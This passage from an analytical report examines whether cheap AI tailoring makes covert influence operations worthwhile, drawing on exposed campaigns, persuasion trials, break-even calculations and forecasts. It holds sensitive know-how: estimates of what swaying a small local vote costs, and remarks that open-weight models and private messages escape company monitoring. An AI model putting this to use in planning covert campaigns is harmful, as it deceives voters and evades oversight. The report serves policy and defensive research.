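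The second operation, Bogus Bylines, appeared to OpenAI to be the work of an Iranian firm for hire, though it could not identify the firm or any client. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 articles. Pitches are worth tailoring because persuading one editor can bring in thousands of readers. But at least one persona bypassed editors by posting articles in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

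The table compares the finest-grained tailoring in each operation with the operation's rating on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI rated the Burke Institute, Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines, and Anthropic rated the rest.

| Operation | Finest tailoring documented | Main route to an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | Country | Fake accounts on X | One |
| LKM's news sites | Country and political leaning | Its own sites and X accounts | Two |
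| BBS's Malaysian platform | Constituency profiles | Fake X accounts and a news site | Two |
| Cloned Iranian activist | Individual | Private chats and the movement's own media | Two |
| Bangladeshi videos | Group | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Network linked to UAE officials | Individual profiles | About 300 social media accounts | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Language and country | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Three |
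| Burke Institute | Country | Telegram channels and social media | Three (lower end) |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Country | FM radio and local news outlets | Four |
| Bogus Bylines | Readers of world news | Independent news outlets | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| Dark Clark | Country | Press coverage of fakes | Five |

OpenAI sees a similar pattern in the 30 operations it has exposed over two and a half years. Those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly because of how the scale is defined, since it reserves Category Four for operations that mainstream media amplify. The cloned activist's low rating also doesn't show that the conversations failed, since the scale isn't designed for private ones. But audience figures also support the pattern. The articles by invented journalists reached outlets with large followings,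 while the same operators' social media comments got few likes, views or replies.

### Help with running the operation

Several operators used AI more for administration than for persuasion. The people behind Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. In Bangui, the operator had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. Iranian state institutions used Claude to write campaign plans and manuals that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

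These savings could be substantial for an organisation the size of the Internet Research Agency, but none of them depends on personalization.

Reports that are easy to produce can also mislead the people who pay for an operation. OpenAI found that Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A sponsor who can't check such claims might keep funding a campaign that persuades nobody.

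### More output, but is it better?

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. Afterwards, the site produced more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, its newer articles were as persuasive as its older ones.

The site therefore appears to have published more articles without making each one less persuasive, which lowers the cost of propaganda even if no article is more persuasive than before. The study compares two periods, so other changes at the site could have contributed. It also provides no evidence on personalization, because all visitors to the site see the same articles.

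Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine operations and concluded that AI had increased their speed and scale, but that the content was still poor and attracted few real people. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes published articles with the AI prompts still in them. Other campaigns used stiff synthetic presenters or obviously fake imitations of celebrities' voices.

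The two assessments are compatible, because a dull article can persuade the people who finish it and still have almost no readers. Wack and colleagues asked people to read the articles, whereas Sadek and Fulde-Hardy looked at how many people engaged with material online.

Outsiders have difficulty judging engagement, though. Shadow Play, a network of pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some videos had no comments and others had probably fake ones. At around $10 for 90,000 fake views, the operators could have bought all the views for about $13,000. But many real viewers never comment. Experts also disagree about CopyCop. Its posts got minimal engagement, yet VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, reported that it had achieved very high visibility.

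Graphika's judgment on quality may already be out of date. Some text on the Burke Institute's website that OpenAI's models had not written called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", a clumsy translation from a Slavic language. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI let the campaign promote itself in several languages without such mistakes, but the posts still did not get many views. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quality of foreign campaigns as well as increase their quantity, but considers their influence on public opinion unproven.

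### What the exposed cases leave out

Each kind of investigator sees only part of an operation. AI companies such as Anthropic can watch an operator plan a campaign and write the material, but they can no longer see the campaign once it goes live. Anthropic also bans operators as soon as it can, so some campaigns in the table may rank low because Anthropic stopped them early. Social media platforms see how the material is distributed but usually not the prompts, so they may be unable to tell whether a message was written for one person or for everyone.

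Operators can also move between AI companies. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT. Neither company can see an operator who runs an open-weight model privately, so the evidence on the agent-run campaigns comes from platforms and government officials.

Individual tailoring is probably the hardest kind to notice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a meaningful share of suspicious activity falls into a gray zone, where a request to translate a text, for example, could be innocent or abusive. A request to make a message more appealing to a nurse who works nights would look just as ordinary. If the operator then sends the message privately, researchers who rely on public engagement figures won't see it.

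Some biases work in the opposite direction. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so it had good reason to publish any other examples of individual persuasion it found. Investigators and contractors can also benefit from making the threat look large. On a Lawfare podcast, disinformation scholar Thomas Rid described a feedback loop in which collective fear of influence operations helps explain why so many Russian contractors are in the business.

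Intelligence agencies may know about operations that the companies miss, but little of what they know becomes public. Three weeks before the US midterm elections, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that officials feared foreign governments would use AI-planned propaganda against the vote, but it was not clear that those governments were already doing so.

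Careful operators are also less likely to get caught than those who leave prompts in their articles, so the exposed operators may be less skilled than average. But a large success would be difficult to hide. To change the minds of 1% of ten million voters through conversations with a 5-point effect, an operator would need two million conversations and the accounts or advertisements to start them. In a local vote with 20,000 voters, changing the minds of 1%, or 200 people, would take only 4,000 conversations. An operation of that size could easily go unnoticed, especially if it used an open-weight model and private messages.

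## For which operators does cheap tailoring change the decision?

A covert campaign in a small local vote could easily go unnoticed, but it still has to be worth running. Since tailoring adds only about 5% to persuasion, it should change the decision only for operators who were already close to breaking even. It could matter more to operators with a few very valuable targets, and to some who can profit without persuading anyone.

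### When a campaign is worth running

An operator gains from a campaign if

**N × e × v > F + N × c + L**

The left side is the benefit, which depends on the number of people the campaign reaches (*N*), the share it persuades (*e*), and the value of each persuaded person to the operator (*v*). The right side is the cost, which consists of fixed costs such as staff and software (*F*), the cost of contacting each person (*c*), and the expected loss from discovery (*L*). The expected loss is the chance that somebody uncovers the operation multiplied by the damage that would do.

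If the haulage company spends $10,000 to persuade 136 people and values persuading each one at $100, the benefit is about $13,600, which leaves $3,600 to cover fixed costs and the risk of discovery. Free tailoring would persuade seven more people and raise that margin to about $4,300. Tailoring would therefore change the decision only if the fixed costs and the expected loss from discovery came to between $3,600 and $4,300.

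An operator's goal may be to change how prominent an idea is compared with rival ideas, rather than to persuade. *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) presents an economic model of such an operator, which can buy quantity, such as simple bots and reused text, or quality, such as original media and content edited by people. The model predicts that operators buy more quality as the stakes rise, and that they work only on the ideas they care about most if even a little influence is expensive. Cheaper AI could therefore draw operators into minor topics that they would once have ignored.

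### Does tailoring make discovery more likely?

Tailoring could change the expected loss in either direction. Repeated text can help investigators connect accounts, and a tailored campaign repeats less text. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) argues that nobody can identify a coordinated AI campaign from isolated messages, and presents a simulator for studying whole campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. But the simulation does not measure how often real investigators miss such campaigns.

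On the other hand, tailoring requires personal data, and storing that data leaves evidence. Britain's data regulator could reconstruct much of Cambridge Analytica's work because it seized the firm's computers. A company that hosts a model may also notice personal profiles in an operator's prompts. A message with too much personal detail may make the reader wonder who sent it.

A small increase in the risk of discovery can cancel the benefit of tailoring. For the haulage company, tailoring is worth about $680. If discovery would cost the company $50,000, tailoring stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of discovery by 1.4 percentage points.

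### A national election and a local vote

Persuading one voter matters much more when fewer people vote. Suppose either side could win by anything up to 10% of the votes, and every margin is equally likely. Winning over one of the other side's voters changes the margin by two votes. If 10 million people vote, the possible margins span 2 million votes, so one convert raises the chance of victory by one in a million. If 20,000 people vote, the possible margins span 4,000 votes, so one convert raises the chance by one in 2,000.

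The table assumes that the operator advertises to every voter and gets the same response as Chen and colleagues' paid advertisements, where 0.9% of people had a conversation, at a cost of $3.67 per conversation. It also assumes that 5% of the people who talk to the chatbot switch sides and don't switch back before the vote.

| | National election | Local vote |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 10 million | 20,000 |
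| Conversations | 88,500 | 177 |
| People persuaded | 4,420 | 9 |
| Increase in the chance of winning | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |
| Cost of the conversations | $325,000 | $650 |
| Value of victory needed to break even | $73 million | $147,000 |
| The same, with free tailoring | $70 million | $140,000 |

The local campaign breaks even for a prize worth a five-hundredth as much, whereas tailoring reduces the break-even value by only 5% for either campaign. Persuading 1% of the local voters would take 4,000 conversations, or one voter in five, but at this response rate only 177 would agree to talk.

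These assumptions are generous to the national campaign, since Kalla and Broockman found no average effect in American general elections. The table also leaves out fixed costs and the risk of discovery, which matter much more to a small campaign. If these come to $5,000, winning the local vote has to be worth about $1.28 million to justify the operation without tailoring, or $1.22 million with it. If AI agents replaced enough staff to cut the $5,000 to $500, the required value would fall to about $260,000, so this operator gains far more from saving on staff than from tailoring.

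### A few hundred officials

The calculation is different for an operator who wants to influence 300 officials. The operator can't buy more officials to contact, so the only way to gain more is to persuade a larger share of them. If tailoring costs *k* per person and increases persuasion by a proportion *g*, it pays when

**g × e × v > k**

At the highest wage in Musser's range, a day of research on one official would cost about $76. With *g* and *e* both at 5%, that is worthwhile only if the operator values persuading an official at more than about $30,500. If a model could do the same research for $1, the threshold would fall to $400.

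A rich operator may well value an official's support at more than $30,500, and could always afford to tailor its appeals by hand. Cheap tailoring would bring in operators who value that support at between $400 and $30,500, such as a small company that wants a local permit. However, the 5% effect comes from a survey of the public. Officials often have staff who can check who is writing to them, so a covert appeal might do much worse.

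### Large state agencies

A large agency often has a budget that it will spend either way, so tailoring changes how it spends the money, not whether it runs a campaign. It may also be unable to spend much of that budget on conversations, because too few people respond to ads. Russia's Project Lakhta spent about $12 million in 2016, enough for 3.3 million conversations at $3.67 each. To start that many at a 0.9% response rate, it would have had to advertise to about 370 million people, more than the population of the United States.

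Such an agency has more reason to look for new ways to reach people. DomainTools estimates that a typical wave of stories from Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign, reaches 1.5 to 2.7 million users. The estimate relies partly on subscriber counts, so many of those users may never have read the stories. DomainTools thinks the aim is to make a narrative familiar through repetition rather than to persuade people directly. Giving everyone a different message would reduce that repetition.

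AI may help states more with choosing an audience than with writing to it. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke argues that whom a state reaches, and when, matters as much as what it says. Yayboke is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI and may have a commercial interest in the subject. But US Senator Mark Warner, who has no such interest, also told Drozdiak that AI can help foreign operators identify audiences.

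Well-funded operators can also be careless. Lawfare describes Pentagon-linked operations in which some fake personas shared links to websites whose footers named US Central Command as the sponsor.

### Small states and parties

AI can make a campaign possible for an operator that could never afford a staff of writers. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that continuous, adaptive campaigns used to require the resources of a well-funded state, but that a local candidate could now run one from a single laptop.

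This is a good argument about fixed costs, but not about personalization, which Olejnik accepts has shown limited effects. Writing fluently in the target audience's language is the crudest kind of tailoring, and also the kind most likely to matter to a newcomer.

Even with cheap tailoring, a newcomer has to find an audience. A newcomer that already has one, such as a party with its members' phone numbers, can contact people very cheaply, and tailoring is an easy way to get a little more out of a limited list. But such a party would probably contact its members even without tailoring.

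### Firms with paying clients

A firm that sells influence operations profits when its fees exceed its costs, even if it changes no minds. Tailoring helps the firm if clients will pay more for it. Clients can rarely measure persuasion, and a promise to address every voter individually sounds impressive, as Cambridge Analytica's marketing showed. Cheap language models make that promise easier to keep, but they also let competitors offer the same thing, which should push fees down.

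A firm can spread the fixed cost of one platform across many clients, but it could then lose many of them at once if discovered.

Some clients may not need messages tailored to individuals. According to *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026), a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published more than 100 reports in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. For that purpose, volume matters more than knowing about individual readers.

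### Lawful campaigns and advertisers

A lawful campaign or company puts its name on its messages, so it has no secret operation to lose. It may already have a customer or voter list. A company also gets clear feedback from its sales, which makes it the operator most likely to profit steadily from small gains. But campaigns and companies would usually advertise anyway, so tailoring mostly changes what they send.

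American campaigns have adopted AI quickly. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

These figures do not show that campaigns personalized anything. Researchers for Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified such advertisements through news reports, disclaimers, AI-generated visuals and deepfakes (videos that show people doing or saying things they never did). By early September, they had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them. That is almost $490,000 per advertisement, which suggests that campaigns showed each one to a large audience instead of writing a different one for each voter.

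Campaigns seem to use AI mainly because it makes production cheaper. Republicans told Axios that AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). More than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Some of them may be personalizing emails or text messages, which a count of advertisements would miss.

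### Whom should a campaign target?

A campaign's best audience may be its opponent's supporters, according to a model in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025). The model has two candidates and voters who are unsure of their own preferences. Political content makes these voters reflect, without misleading them, and their reaction moves them slightly towards one candidate or the other. They vote only if their preference is strong enough to outweigh the burden of voting, such as the time it takes.

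In one of their examples, Lucy leans towards candidate A and Ryan leans equally strongly towards candidate B. Each has a 73% chance of voting. If Lucy sees a political advertisement, there is an 80% chance that it confirms her view, which raises her chance of voting to 81%, and a 20% chance that it gives her doubts, which cuts her chance of voting to 40%. On average, she becomes about one point less likely to vote for A, even though the advertisement usually strengthens her support. Candidate A should therefore advertise to Ryan, who becomes less likely to vote for B by the same amount.

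Which groups a candidate should target depends on how hard people find it to vote. If more people find it easy than hard, as one empirical study suggests, candidates gain only by targeting groups that lean towards their opponent. If more people find it hard, candidates should target their own side. If moderate difficulty is the most common, a candidate may gain from targeting two separate groups, their own mild supporters and their opponent's strong ones. Under compulsory voting, the best targets are the opponent's supporters who are closest to indifferent. A candidate who cares only about winning should also favor swing constituencies, where a vote is more likely to decide the result.

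Eldar and Hidir's model of "microtargeting" covers targeting but not personalization. The candidates choose who sees political content but cannot tailor it to the reader. A campaign could follow this strategy with one generic advertisement and some knowledge of how each group tends to vote. A language model that could reliably write something to give Ryan doubts would work better than the generic advertisement, but Eldar and Hidir's model does not show whether that is possible.

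### Payoffs that need no persuasion

An operator can also gain by changing what people talk about. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and Warren discuss a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The campaign invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his wife, including $1 million of Cartier jewelry. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could count the posts that repeated the story. Across 11 such stories, the invented story accounted for an average of 8% of posts about Zelenskyy on X in the following week.

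That is a large share for a planted story, although it doesn't measure how many people saw or believed the posts. Some of the posts may have come from the campaign's own influencers or from people debunking the story. Tailoring would not have helped, because many people have to repeat the same story for it to dominate a conversation.

Operators can also crowd out a conversation they dislike. Before the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, accounts linked to China posted tens of thousands of unrelated messages with the hashtag #GenocideGames, which activists were using to discuss the treatment of Uyghurs. Linvill and Warren explain that this made the real discussion harder to find. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reports that the United States similarly wanted AI propaganda overseas to "suppress dissenting arguments". Cheap text helps with this, but it does not have to be tailored to particular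 readers.

Personal data might be more useful for discouraging people from voting. Eldar and Hidir mention a 2010 campaign in Trinidad and Tobago that Cambridge Analytica claimed had swung an election by encouraging young Black people to abstain. The firm had an obvious reason to exaggerate. If the campaign worked, it apparently did so by choosing the right group and giving everyone in it the same message.

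Operators who report to a superior, as Dark Clark's operators did, can benefit from looking busy. A million different messages would look impressive in a report, but private conversations are harder to show a superior than a newspaper article is.

Tailoring probably helps most with harassment. The operator has already chosen the victim, who is likely to see the messages, and personal details can make abuse more frightening. In October 2019, thousands of accounts linked to China attacked Daryl Morey, then general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, after he tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong. Morey apologized, but the NBA also had a lot of business in China, so the attacks may not have been the reason. If they were, the operation worked by putting pressure on one person. AI could let a much smaller operator do the same, and its success wouldn't depend on the number of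 voters or the 0.43-point gain from personalization.

### How rivals, audiences and platforms respond

Any advantage from tailoring will shrink if rivals copy it. In Linvill and Warren's model, an idea's prominence is its strength divided by the combined strength of all the ideas on the topic. Two equally strong ideas each have a 50% share. If tailoring makes one of them 5% stronger, its share rises to 51.2%, but returns to 50% once the other side does the same. Likewise, if candidate A advertises to Ryan and candidate B advertises to Lucy, both pay for advertising and lose about one point, and neither gains on the other. A covert operator may keep its advantage longer because rivals can't respond until they notice the campaign.

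Olejnik expects every side in elections to use these tools soon, making access roughly equal, so that only how well each side uses them matters. That seems right for established parties, but a local group with no advertising budget would not become their equal just by having the same model.

Audiences may also become less trusting. Some campaign operatives told Axios that voters might dismiss AI advertisements as "slop" or conclude that the people behind them were dishonest. Voters often can't rely on a label to identify these ads, since more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). If general suspicion made every message 5% less persuasive, it would cancel the average gain from tailoring. Operators would still have a reason to tailor, because generic messages would also become less persuasive, but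 they would be no better off than before.

Higher advertising prices could also cancel out the gain from tailoring. Platforms sell limited space to the highest bidders. If tailoring makes each view 5% more valuable to every advertiser, competition could push prices up by about 5%, and the platforms would collect the benefit. In an election year, covert operators bid against much larger buyers. Political ad spending on the midterms had approached $2 billion by late May 2026, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

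### Will cheap tailoring bring in many new operators?

Cheap AI has probably already brought in some new operators, such as the person in rural Bangladesh who wrote false stories with Claude. Eldar and Hidir write that precise targeting can help small movements find their audience, but they worry that authoritarian movements would benefit most. If many small operators each influence a few people, their total effect could be considerable even though no single campaign looks important.

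But an operation can produce material without gaining influence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. A related group of accounts spread false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI put that activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale because it stayed on one platform and most posts got little or no visible engagement. Dark Clark, by contrast, reached Category Five by getting its stories into real newspapers.

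The two positions are compatible because one concerns how many operators can start a campaign and the other concerns how many people they influence. Lower fixed costs mostly account for the number of operators, and reach and credibility mostly account for the number of people influenced. Tailoring messages to individuals adds little to either number, except where an operator can already reach a few valuable targets.

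AI could have a larger effect if it also made credibility cheaper. In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* argues that this gives a claim more credibility than any social media post could. The operator also wouldn't need to start a conversation, because the user has already asked a question. The chatbot would tailor its answer to that question at no cost to the operator.

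## What has been forecast, and which indicators would show the economics changing?

Researchers began predicting how language models would change influence operations before many operators had tried one. Most of their predictions about who would use the models, and for what, have come true. Much less evidence supports the stronger warnings about effects on voters. Published forecasts rarely quantify the cost of changing one person's mind, so it helps to know which measurements would show that cost falling.

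### Seven predictions from 2023

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* grew out of an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy. In it, Goldstein and colleagues made seven predictions about the people who run operations, how they behave and what they publish. The predictions have no dates or probabilities, and many are worded as possibilities, so they can only be scored roughly.

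| Prediction | What has happened since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More, and more varied, propagandists | Users of Claude included one person in rural Bangladesh, a French advertising agency and an exiled opposition movement | Probably right |
| Hired firms become more important | Firms in France, Türkiye and Israel ran or sold operations | Plausible, but the growth is unproven |
| Campaigns grow in scale | LKM's fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Right |
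| Existing methods become cheaper | Operators saved effort on translation, reports and staff management | Right |
| New methods appear, such as one-on-one chatbots | One clear case, with dozens of contacts | Right, on a small scale |
| Messages become more credible and persuasive | AI beats human experts in experiments | Right in experiments, unproven in real campaigns |
| Operations become harder to discover | Nobody knows how many operations remain hidden | Impossible to score |

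Hired firms may have become more important for reasons unrelated to AI. Goldstein and colleagues had already noticed political clients turning to marketing and public relations firms, and we can't separate that older trend from the effect of language models using a list of exposed firms. Cheap models could even take business from these firms by letting clients do the work themselves.

The prediction about content covers both credibility and persuasiveness, and the field evidence is better for credibility. In an early experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe, researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often, and on others the response rates were indistinguishable.

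The evidence on persuasiveness comes from surveys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, lists an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda had an effect of 21.2 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. Newer models do better. In a contest between AI and human experts run by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. But Wack and colleagues found that a real propaganda site's articles were equally persuasive before and after the site adopted AI.

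The prediction about discovery was based on the assumption that varied text would be harder to trace. Exposed operations can't show whether it is, because they don't include any that investigators missed. AI has also created a new way for operations to get caught, since the companies that host the models can monitor their use.

Goldstein and colleagues thought that models might soon write a different article for each combination of reader characteristics, but that the benefit would depend on how much more persuasive these articles were than one or a few written by people. That comparison mixes the advantage of AI over human writers with the gain from tailoring. Later trials separated the two, and the gain from tailoring was about 5%.

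They also wondered whether operators would do better with models built for persuasion. The experiments in *Science* suggest this depends on the model. A reward model trained on persuasive conversations made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial ones only 0.6 points more.

### Warnings before the 2024 elections

Some commentators made less careful forecasts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites a May 2023 Business Insider article headlined "The next election can't handle a world powered by ChatGPT".

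Experienced forecasters expected slower change than policy professionals did. Frick (2023), in *INFER crowd and expert forecasts shape a talk for government officials*, compared users of INFER, a forecasting platform, with officials and policy experts attending a seminar for the US Defense Department. The INFER users gave the lower probability on all six questions about AI and disinformation. They put the chance of more government bans on AI models at 36%, compared with 54% for the seminar's participants. For the adoption of technology that traces where an image came from, the figures were 29% and 42%.

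Lower probabilities did not necessarily make INFER's forecasters more accurate. Some questions were about defences, so the same caution led them to expect both attacks and protection to develop slowly. Another question was about influence campaigns using a large language model, which soon became common. OpenAI alone exposed 30 operations in the two and a half years to October 2026.

Their caution about effects looks better justified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world, or effective relative to human-made material. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was counted as AI-generated, although automated classifiers may miss AI text that reads like a person's. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan and India, but we can't infer from this how many votes they changed.

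The people who warned about AI in the 2024 elections were right that operators would use it, but they still lack evidence that it swung an election. Few studies could have detected such an effect, so the lack of evidence does not establish that AI had no effect.

### Swarms of AI agents

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), later published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predict that one operator will be able to use swarms of AI agents to run thousands of personas. They expect these agents to coordinate in real time, join online communities, pass for human, test messages continuously and stay active for years.

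The paper's main concern is that a swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular, since people often adjust their views to what their peers seem to think. A swarm could also harass individuals, discourage people from voting, or fill the web with text that later AI models learn from.

Schroeder and colleagues accept that earlier operations achieved little. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this to human labour, blunt messages and slow testing, all of which AI could improve. But the campaign also failed to reach a broad audience, and cheaper labour doesn't automatically solve that.

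Continuous testing faces a statistical limit too. The paper suggests that swarms could run millions of small tests and spread the winning messages at machine speed. Suppose 1% of people respond to a message, and tailoring raises that to 1.05%, a 5% relative improvement. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, an operator would need to show each version to about 640,000 people to detect the difference. Detecting a doubling of the response rate would take only about 2,300 people per version. A swarm could therefore find messages that are much better than the rest, but would soon run out of people if it looked for small gains. The tests would also measure which messages get a response, and those may not be the ones that change minds.

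This limit does not affect the argument about apparent agreement. If a hundred fake personas make an opinion look normal in a forum, everyone who reads the forum sees them, so the operator doesn't have to start a conversation with each reader. Experiments on one-to-one persuasion provide little evidence of how well this tactic would work. The agent-run campaigns that The New York Times described in 2026 suggest that such coordination has begun, but officials and researchers gave no evidence that those campaigns persuaded anyone.

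### What expert reviews and panels expect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two possible futures without giving probabilities. Manipulation risks could rise sharply as companies train models differently and people come to depend on them, or they could level off because manipulating people is harder in the real world than in the laboratory.

The review contrasts studies in which personalization added about 3 points of persuasion with others that found small or no effects. A 3-point gain would be about seven times the 0.43 points found in the large political experiments. The review also reports that ten times as much training computation adds about 1.8 points, slightly more than the 1.59 in the published version of the same study. At the published rate, a hundredfold increase in training computation would raise a 10.6-point effect to about 13.8 points and lower the cost per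 persuaded person by just under a quarter.

Forecasting surveys have mostly covered other dangers. The highlights of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public in May and June 2026, include no question on persuasion or influence operations. The closest question is about democracies becoming authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will do so by 2040. Respondents who expected more such cases pointed to surveillance, censorship and repression, which don't depend on persuading people.

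The same experts expect Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Many mentioned personalized messages as a cause. Tailoring messages should become worth its cost sooner in fraud than in politics, because one victim can bring in thousands of dollars and the criminal knows immediately whether the message worked. A jump in fraud losses would therefore be poor evidence that political persuasion had become cheaper.

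### How AI companies treat persuasion

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a severe risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for managing such risks, rated each of the four from low to critical.

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, surveyed 421 people about AI progress and asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a "high" persuasion rating by the end of 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview model had scored "medium". On the forecasting site Metaculus, 11 forecasters put the chance at 52% in December 2024 (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, 2024). Ten members of a student group on the site put it at 41% in February 2025, and a later Metaculus figure was 15%.

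The forecasting question asked what OpenAI would report about its models' persuasion risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three risks in April of that year and left out persuasion, so the company stopped reporting it. Binksmith and colleagues said they would therefore record the answer as ambiguous, which means nobody will find out whose forecast was right.

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that downgrading the risk was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An outside AI safety researcher thought the downgrade was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon.

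Manipulation has since returned to the company's documents, though with a lower status. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and explicitly includes influence operations. It defines three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

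That position on costs is sensible, because no test of a model can measure how many strangers will agree to talk to it. But OpenAI can't monitor an operator who runs another developer's open-weight model.

In contrast, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a threshold at which a model needs extra safeguards. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds in some areas to catch less extreme risks earlier. Many small campaigns in local votes could still fall below the critical level, because none would cause severe harm alone.

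Schroeder and colleagues want companies to run standard persuasion tests before release and publish the scores. The scores would be more useful for judging costs if the tests also compared tailored messages with the best generic ones.

### Which indicators to watch

The table lists measurements that could show the economics changing. The thresholds are this report's own judgements, and none of the named sources proposed them. Leading indicators should move before operators benefit, and lagging indicators only afterwards.

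| Indicator | Latest reading | Source | Threshold that would change the forecast | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization gain in preregistered trials | 0.43 points, about 5% | Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Science* | 25% over the best generic message, in two independent trials | Leading |
| Field trials that measure behaviour | No consistent rise in engagement from tailored advertisements | El Fraihi and colleagues | Tailoring raises votes, donations or sign-ups by 25% | Leading |
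| Cost of one voluntary political conversation | $3.68 | Chen and colleagues | Under $1, unpaid, with at least two messages from the user | Leading |
| Share of chatbot conversations about elections or voting | 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, September 2026 | Anthropic, cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | 5% | Leading |
| Price of credible fake accounts | $0.26 to verify an empty American account; no reliable series for established ones | University of Cambridge | A 90% fall in the price of accounts with real followers | Leading |
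| Persuasion-trained open-weight models | A small model rose from about 6 points to about 9 | Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Science* | A free model beats the best commercial one by 5 points | Leading |
| Vendors' prices and contracts | No confirmed price for individual tailoring | Anthropic's account of BBS; the GoLaxy files | Three clients renew contracts that charge extra for it | Usually lagging |
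| Proof of individual profiles in use | One clear case, with dozens of people | Anthropic | One operation tailors conversations for 10,000 people | Lagging |
| Exposed operations at Category Four or above | 3 of 11 | Anthropic and OpenAI | More than half of at least 30 operations in one year | Lagging |

If tailoring persuaded 25% more people, it would cut the cost per persuaded person by a fifth and could make detailed profiles worth buying. A gain of that size is about 2 points, no bigger than the margin of error in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, so detecting it takes a large trial.

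Trials should also test better methods of personalization. In *Tailored to you*, people preferred answers from a model trained on users' preferences to answers from a model that had their details in its instructions. People can prefer an answer without changing their opinion, but the result suggests there may be better ways to tailor messages than putting a short profile in the instructions.

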